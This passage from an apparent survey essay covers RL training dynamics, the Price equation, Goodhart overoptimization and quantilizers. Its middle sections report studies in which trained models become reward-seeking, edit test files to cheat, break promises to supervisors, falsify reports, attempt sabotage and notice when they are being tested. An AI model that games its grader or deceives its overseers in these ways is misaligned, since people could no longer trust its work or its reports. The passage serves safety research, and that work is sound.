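A trait therefore spreads if the outputs that have more of it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. The covariance formula for β is a special case in which the weights grow exponentially with the payoff.

Some traits are properties of a network's internal activity, and training can change them even in an output whose probability stays the same. If the trait score of an output changes by Δs during the step, the full change in the average is

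ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the *Price equation*, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe evolution. The first term is *selection* and the second is *transmission*. Suppose two outputs are equally likely, and an internal feature of the model has the value 2 in one and 4 in the other. If training makes the second output three times as likely as the first, selection raises the average from 3 to 3.5. If training also raises both values by 1, transmission brings the average to 4.5. For traits of the text itself, transmission is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

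The equation holds for every update, but we can't use it to predict one because the weights depend on the policy after the step. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes between *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from different points in training.

They first applied it to a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

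Unlimited optimization wouldn't remove such a trait. An ideal policy in this simulation picks the highest-quality action for each prompt. If half of all actions have the trait and its underlying correlation with quality is 0.5, about 83% of these best actions have it. The trait would settle at that rate, even though the reward never depends on it.

### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were right and trained three copies of the model in each condition. Each copy received 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update.

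To measure the influence of hints, the researchers asked the model 512 further questions twice each, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another wrong answer. This comparison leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway.

The Price equation shows why the accuracy of the hints matters. Suppose a model follows the hint in 30% of its attempts and otherwise guesses at random, and one update makes each correct answer 10% more likely relative to the wrong ones. The middle column gives the resulting change in how often this imaginary model follows hints, and the last column gives what Soubki and colleagues found after training.

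| Share of training hints that were right | Change after one update in the example | Measured influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 points | Near zero |
| 25% | 0 | Near zero |
| 50% | +0.5 points | Nearly complete |
| 75% | +1.0 points | Nearly complete |
| 90% | +1.3 points | Nearly complete |

In the example, following the hint beats guessing among the four options only if the hint is right more than 25% of the time. For a model that can do some arithmetic, the hint must be right more often than that to help.

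Unlike a fox's floppy ears, following hints helps to earn the reward when the hints are more accurate than the model's own arithmetic. But it falls well short of ideal pursuit of the reward. If half the hints are right, a model that follows all of them answers half the questions correctly, whereas doing the arithmetic would get them all right. The model seems to have settled on a second-best strategy, like the three-action system that stayed on B for most of its training.

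The changes that Soubki and colleagues estimated with the Price equation added up to within 0.033 of the measured influence, on a scale where 1 means the hint fully determines the answer. This agreement shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance. It doesn't confirm a theory of training, because the equation is true by definition.

A third test tracked 15 features of the internal activity of another model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on grade-school math problems. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so transmission was zero. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those with a negative correlation became weaker. These changes leveled off after three to five updates, while training accuracy kept improving.

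### When reward-seeking should take over

The *grader* is the program or model that scores answers during RL. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it works out what the grader rewards and lets that guide its behavior. This can be hard to notice, because doing what the grader rewards usually means doing the task well. A model can also score highly without reward-seeking. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training problem without representing the grader at all.

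*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when training should favor reward-seeking. The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on local skills, such as a trick that works in one type of problem. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- The *skill gap* is how much more reward the model earns when it reasons about the reward than when it doesn't.
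- *Learnability* is how fast each kind of skill improves with practice. A skill that the model uses more often also gets more practice.
- *Transfer* is how much training in one environment (a type of task with its own scoring) changes behavior in others.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over skills specific to that environment if it starts with an advantage and those skills improve too slowly to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to pull ahead. With more environments, transfer matters too, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards might be useful in all of them, unlike a trick that may only work on one kind of puzzle.

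As a result, reward-seeking dominates at the end of training when the number of environments exceeds a threshold, called the *critical diversity*. This threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line.

A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking. While p is small, the update rule from the three-action example raises it by an amount proportional to p² times the skill gap, which lowers 1/p by an amount proportional to the gap. The gap closes as local skills improve, so 1/p can fall by only a limited total, K, over all of training. Reward-seeking takes over if K is larger than the starting value of 1/p.

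Now suppose there are N environments, and each passes on a fraction c of its effect on reward-seeking to every other one, while local skills don't transfer. The total becomes K(1 + c(N − 1)). With K = 10 and c = 0.1, the critical diversity is:

| Share of reward-seeking at the start | Critical number of environments |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 991 |
| 0.01% | 9,991 |

Each time reward-seeking becomes ten times rarer, the critical diversity rises about tenfold. But if local skills transferred just as well, the gap would close faster by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference in this calculation.

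The straight line in *Physics of RL* comes from equations and simulations, not from trained language models. The simulations assume that reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. They also assume that getting better at a task directly does not improve reward-seeking attempts, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on the local skills and add overhead, in which case further improving those skills would work better. Another thought that context-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to find. The essay proposes testing these points on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer.

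The starting share also matters within a single environment. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another simple model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training strengthens what is already common.

### Varied training on a fixed budget

The Price equation gives the total change in a trait but doesn't identify what caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures making a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on models trained with several RL pipelines. They want to find which pressures spread harmful traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the behavior afterwards.

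The framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even if the amount of computation stays the same. For example, if a developer divides 10,000 updates evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. A strategy that works in every environment and transfers fully between them gets 10,000 updates in both cases.

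If the prediction is correct, we can't tell from the amount of computation alone when a trait will take over. Given two training runs with the same reward rule and the same number of updates, the trait could take over in only one of them because one used more varied problems.

### Does more training make a model side with its grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this trait in a real training run. They tested whether a model's behavior would change when given different information about what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the test. They therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present a false claim as fact.

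They made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is

rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them.

A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the users. A gap of zero could mean that both have equal influence or that neither has any.

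The documents have to say that the grader disagrees with someone else, because a model may otherwise assume that different authorities agree. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favored comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of coding style on 14 sets of tasks, comparing the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three comparisons. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints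 weren't simply more responsive to every authority in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of longer programming exercises.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

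| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents favored honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A test under those conditions alone would have suggested that training had made the model more honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

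### How far to trust the grader gap

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please known authorities, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already favored the grader, and training moved it toward users but did not fully reverse this preference.

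Redwood Research ran a more independent check with two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their code. Averaged over the three opponents, the grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating, which suggests that these models had learned something broader than editing test files.

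The main weakness is that the evidence about continued training comes from one run of one model. Four checkpoints are also too few to show whether the change was gradual or happened in a few short bursts. Differences between the two sets of documents could bias the size of any single gap, but are less likely to explain why the gap grows during training. The gap might also grow because later checkpoints absorb or recall the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and concluded that it didn't adequately explain the increase.

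In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in another model and did not find it. vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR.

The two studies differ in several ways. Højmark and colleagues followed one run through four checkpoints, while vigji compared versions from before and after the RLVR stage. Olmo had already been trained on example answers and preferences before RLVR. Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's parameters on the documents, whereas vigji trained *adapters*, small sets of additional parameters. But adapters probably don't explain the difference in results by themselves, because Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps when they used adapters for gpt-oss-120b.

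Højmark and colleagues warn that when this method finds nothing in a new model, either the model may not be reward-seeking or the documents may not have taken hold. They had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably. The Olmo result is still useful evidence against the idea that any RLVR will produce a measurable increase. It also fits the toy model, in which the outcome depends on the starting share, the skill gap and the variety of training.

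RLVR does seem to have changed another trait in the same family of models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three more weeks of RLVR. The later version was about twice as likely to mention that it might be taking a test. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without caring about the grade.

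### Does learning to cheat change everything else?

A model that learns to exploit flaws in its grader might also start to misbehave in other ways. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow fault leads to much broader ones. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an example in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They told models about possible exploits, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained them on real coding environments from the AI company Anthropic. When the models learned to cheat, misbehavior on unrelated tests, including attempted sabotage, rose sharply.

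In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced this result outside a company's own training environments. The models they tested included the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Models that learned about the exploits from prompts produced the most extreme misbehavior, but some that learned from documents misbehaved more often overall. Models also misbehaved more often when they reasoned about the exploit.

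Cheating doesn't always have this effect. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) links to a study that used RL alone and found reward hacking without egregious misalignment. The results may differ because the documents and prompts in the other experiments made cheating and misbehavior occur together more often in the models' outputs. In terms of the Price equation, the same exploit could then have a high covariance with misbehavior in one model and almost none in another.

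*Inoculation prompting* is meant to weaken this connection. During training, the prompt presents the exploit as acceptable, so the model can cheat without disobeying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this can partly prevent the wider misbehavior, but undesirable effects may remain. Puria adds that it might strengthen reward-seeking while tying it to situations that resemble training, so a model that behaves well in tests unlike its training could still have the trait.

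The Price equation also limits how suddenly a trait can change. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so for a trait of the text itself,

|ΔT| ≤ SD(ω) × SD(s).

For a trait that is either present or absent, SD(s) is at most 0.5. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, such a trait can't change by more than one percentage point in one update. For a trait that occurs in 1% of outputs, the limit is about 0.2 points. But 100 such updates can transform a model's behavior, and they would look like a jump on a graph of 10,000 updates. A rare but successful exploit can become common quickly after a long period with little progress, so a trait that accompanies it can appear to jump at the same time.

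## When the written goal differs from the intended one

The most important thing a goal can leave out is what its designers wanted. If the goal is only a proxy for this, a larger budget can bring the system's score close to the best attainable while making its results worse by the intended goal. The optimization still works in this case, but it brings the system closer to perfect pursuit of the written goal, which would be bad by the designers' own standards.

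Optimizing a written goal that differs from the intended one is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call it *overoptimization* when optimizing the written goal, or proxy, further makes the intended result worse.

### The overoptimization curves

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of judgments, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or RL, and tracked the gold model's score.

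Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, in nats. The gain in gold score, R, followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimization erodes it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. It falls back to zero at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at e times the peak's d for RL. The KL divergence at these points is 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for RL.

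Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n is unlikely to get that far in practice. RL can get that far because its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using at most 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The RL curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

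Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to RL didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training level off sooner, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

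The gold model stands in for what people want, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the two. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so a capable reward-seeking model might not follow these curves.

### What later measurements changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the RL curve fit the results well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

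The 2022 experiments found no clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K reflects how selective a policy can be, as in the estimate √(2 ln n) for the best of n normal scores. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the system can't do better than pick the best relevant one.

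They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the amount of preference data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Returns to preference data therefore diminish steeply, but the results for that proxy barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. Tests on the larger proxies favored √(log M).

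The law suggests letting the amount of optimization, K, grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, M. A hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more nats of optimization. But the bound doesn't explain why the gold score falls, because it describes the best possible use of the data, under which the score levels off.

### Sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for abrupt changes in behavior. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulations: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable by using larger networks, training them longer, and giving them finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

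As the networks got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, three in traffic and one in epidemic policy, it dropped suddenly as behavior changed, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the fifth, insulin dosing, the decline was not sudden.

In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and another is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 travel at 27 meters per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30 meters per second and the average over all 21 is 28.6, which is 6% higher even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

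The change is abrupt when the budget passes a switch point because the agent adopts a different strategy, blocking the ramp, rather than getting better at merging. A small advantage on the proxy is enough to make an agent switch, however much worse the new strategy is by the intended goal.

Each network size required a separate training run, so the graphs don't show one system changing as it learns. The researchers also designed the proxies to be flawed, so four out of nine is not an estimate of how often sudden drops occur elsewhere.

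The other kinds of capability gave more varied results. In Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward, even though the researchers had classed that proxy as harmless when they varied network size. In the traffic simulation, finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy score about the same. More testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic simulation, though it gave the agent new information and not just more power to optimize. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have missed the fall in true reward in both simulations.

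The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even in some where the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Running out of room

Several theories explain why the intended result first improves and then gets worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and every reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in that shape. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side.

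Suppose a robot works six hours a day. Delivering a parcel takes two hours and scanning one takes one hour. The designers want deliveries, but the written goal gives one point for each delivery or scan. Starting from nothing, the fastest way to gain points is to add deliveries and scans in equal numbers. At two of each, the day is full. The robot can then gain points only by replacing each delivery with two scans, and it ends with six scans and no deliveries. Its points rise from 0 to 4 to 6, while its deliveries go from 0 to 2 and back to 0.

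The turn disappears if the goal gives more than two points for a delivery, because the robot then shifts toward three deliveries and no scans instead. Karwowski and colleagues measure a proxy's error as the angle between it and the intended goal. In this example, the angle is 45° when deliveries and scans earn equal points, and the turn disappears below about 27°. Near that angle, a small change in the proxy completely changes the final behavior.

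The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle is at most θ. A step is certain not to hurt any goal within that angle only if it points within 90° − θ of the proxy's own direction. They should therefore stop as soon as

gain in proxy score per unit of distance < sin θ × (gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction).

With equal points and θ = 45°, the right-hand side is 1. The robot gains 1.41 points per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops it at the peak, which is two deliveries.

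The rule also sometimes stops training when continuing would help. If deliveries earn three points, θ is about 18° and the right-hand side is again 1. The gain on the second stretch is again 0.45, so training stops with the robot making about 2.6 deliveries a day, although further training would have brought it to three.

Karwowski and colleagues ran tests in small simulated environments such as grids and mazes of random transitions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on θ and may give no protection if that limit is too low.

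### Omitted features and scarce resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) trace the harm to competition for resources. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.

If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the written goal ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

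Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 for each attribute in the proxy and 7 for each of the others, and no attribute can go below zero. If it always treats the two members of each pair alike, the results are:

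| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total improves at first because the service started with too little revenue and engagement. If it had started with every attribute at 5, the first step would have lowered the total.

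Here the loss is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The total value must drop below any given level when any attribute becomes extreme enough in either direction. If the omitted attributes can also fall far enough, the final value falls below any level we name.

People can avoid this outcome by revising the proxy as conditions change, but then the goal is no longer fixed. In a related calculation for RL, Gao and colleagues showed that dividing a run into k equal stages and training a new reward model for each would raise the final gain by βd ln k, if α and β stay the same at every stage. They did not test that assumption.

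A proxy can also cause severe harm when it omits nothing from the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that gets a large reward M for reaching its final goal, then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. If 99 unrewarded steps follow each success, the reward for success averages at most M/100 per step. Waiting in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step, so an agent that maximizes the average proxy reward never finishes the task.

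*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that all such failures start with compression. A single score can't capture everything people value, so very different behaviors receive the same score. For example, a weak grader might rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally, and the fabricated one is easier to produce. This idea helps organize the examples, but it doesn't predict the budget at which a system will switch from one behavior to the other.

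### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy score U into the intended value V and an error X. The outcome depends on whether the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. With a heavy tail, a system can get a very high proxy score while staying extremely close to the base distribution.

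Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. Consider two policies that make very large errors more common and otherwise keep the base proportions:

| Size of error | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

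The second policy behaves like the base 99.999% of the time, so its average intended value hardly changes. A KL penalty can't rule out such policies, because larger errors allow the same gain at an even smaller divergence. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.024.

Training won't necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for strings of text with high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02. It would also add about 13 nats of divergence, because the string is so improbable. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain overoptimization in models like these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors instead depend on the intended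 value, so that answers with inflated proxy scores tend to be bad ones.

### When more optimization keeps helping

The covariance formula from the discussion of deliberation costs makes this precise. If the probability of an output is proportional to its base probability times e^(βU), then

dE[V]/dβ = Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X).

The intended value V falls only where its covariance with the error X is below −Var(V). This requires outputs with large positive errors to be bad enough to outweigh the benefit of selecting for V.

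If X and V are independent in the base distribution and have light tails, no downturn occurs. The factor e^(βU) splits into e^(βV) and e^(βX), so V has the same distribution it would have if the system were optimizing V alone with the same β. The error moves the policy further from the base without making its results worse. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for independent, normally distributed noise, and inferred that the downturn in their experiments had another cause. They mainly attribute it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

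Errors that average zero are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with standard deviation 2, and otherwise it is zero. If we keep only the highest-scoring third of outputs, the average V is about 0.74. If we keep only the top 3%, it is about 0.31, because most of the highest scores now belong to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for ever stricter selection as 0, but the average eventually climbs back toward 1.)

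Independence isn't required if the proxy score of every answer equals its expected intended value, given all the available data. Any policy based on the same data then has the same expected value under both goals, so raising one raises the other. Aouad and colleagues use such a proxy in their proofs. A trained reward model rarely meets this condition for unusual answers, which strong optimization favors.

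### Limiting the budget on purpose

If designers can't make the proxy accurate enough, they can limit how hard the system pursues it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantilizer* to do this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

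A q-quantilizer ranks actions by their proxy score and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best-scoring tenth. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

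expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designers don't know what the cost is. If a human trader causes a crash on one day in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the trader's daily behavior as its base distribution causes one on at most one day in 10,000.

Best-of-n obeys the same bound with n in place of 1/q. It can return an action a only if a is among the n samples, which has probability at most nD(a). A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* accordingly recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good.

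In the three-action system, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. If B is the flattering action, the rate of flattery rises from 9.9% to 99%, the full tenfold increase the bound allows. Best-of-10 picks B 64% of the time. So the bound limits rare harms but does little to limit bad behavior that is already common in the base.

Limiting the ratio of probabilities also rules out policies that a limit on KL divergence permits. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats made certain outputs 10¹³ times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times as likely.

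The best q depends on the average hidden cost of the base, k. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the base. The quantilizer's average score is then 1 − q/2, so its result after subtracting the hidden cost is at least

1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. Following the base guarantees only 0.495, and so does a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

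If the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages k in the base distribution, no strategy with an equally good guarantee on expected cost has a higher proxy score than the quantilizer. A strategy that makes some action up to 1/q times as likely as the base does could have an expected cost of k/q, because the entire cost might fall on that action. Among strategies with the same maximum ratio, the quantilizer has the highest proxy score.

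The assumption about the base is strong. *When to use quantilization* defends it by arguing that people who demonstrate a task may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when a proxy may underrate actions without limit, only imitating the base has any guarantee.

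Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. They achieved a higher true reward than full optimization in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in one, where a simulated robot had to hop forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but Carey had to train approximations from a limited number of demonstrations.

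Even an exact quantilizer can be dangerous if its base distribution occasionally produces a disaster. If one in a million base actions is disastrous, the bound at q = 10⁻⁶ allows every action the quantilizer takes to be disastrous. The guarantee is therefore weakest for tasks that require very rare actions. If manipulative plans score highest, the ranking can also concentrate harm within the top share.

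Long tasks make this worse, because a system that separately quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times as likely as it was in the base. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by quantilizing whole policies, and gives an efficient algorithm for environments with finitely many states. For large neural networks, training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. Best-of-n needs no such training, but using it to imitate the top billionth of the base's behavior would require about a billion samples for every decision.

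## Ideals that limited agents may never approach

Quantilizers stop short of the ideal because perfect pursuit of a flawed goal can be disastrous. This reasoning assumes that there is a single ideal and that a larger budget brings a system closer to it. Either assumption can fail, even when the goal is exactly what the designers intended.

### No best option

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock posed in 1983. If a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, when should we drink it?

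Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 − 1/(t + 2) if someone drinks it after t years, and nothing if nobody ever does. The wine gains value every year, so there is no best date to drink it. A planner that considers dates up to h years ahead and commits to the best of them drinks in year h. As h grows, the planner's score approaches 1, but the date it chooses gets later without limit.

A planner that reconsiders every year does much worse. If it looks at least one year ahead, it always finds that waiting is better, so it never drinks and scores 0. A planner that doesn't look ahead drinks immediately and scores 0.5.

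Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider a similar offer, in which God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has an upper limit, they suggest the vague guideline of picking a very large number. The wine, for example, reaches 99% of its limiting value after 98 years. If the value has no upper limit, even this guideline doesn't apply, and we can only rank the options against each other.

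A finite list of dates always includes a best one (or a tie for best), so this failure can occur only when there are infinitely many options. Discounting also prevents it in this example. If each year's delay multiplies the value by 0.9, the best time to drink is after two years. With a factor of 0.999, it is after 30 years.

### Good choices with a bad limit

In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

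Taking piece 1 seems right whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many other pieces, she gets more apple and can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

Suppose staying is worth 10, the whole apple is worth 1, and each piece is half the size of the one before. Taking only the first n pieces then gives Eve a total of 11 − 1/2ⁿ, while taking every piece gives her 1. A system with a budget of n considers only the first n pieces and takes all of them. Once its budget reaches k, it always takes piece k. As the budget grows, its score approaches 11, which no policy can exceed. But the policy made up of these settled choices takes every piece and scores 1. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this type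 of case a "discontinuity at infinity".

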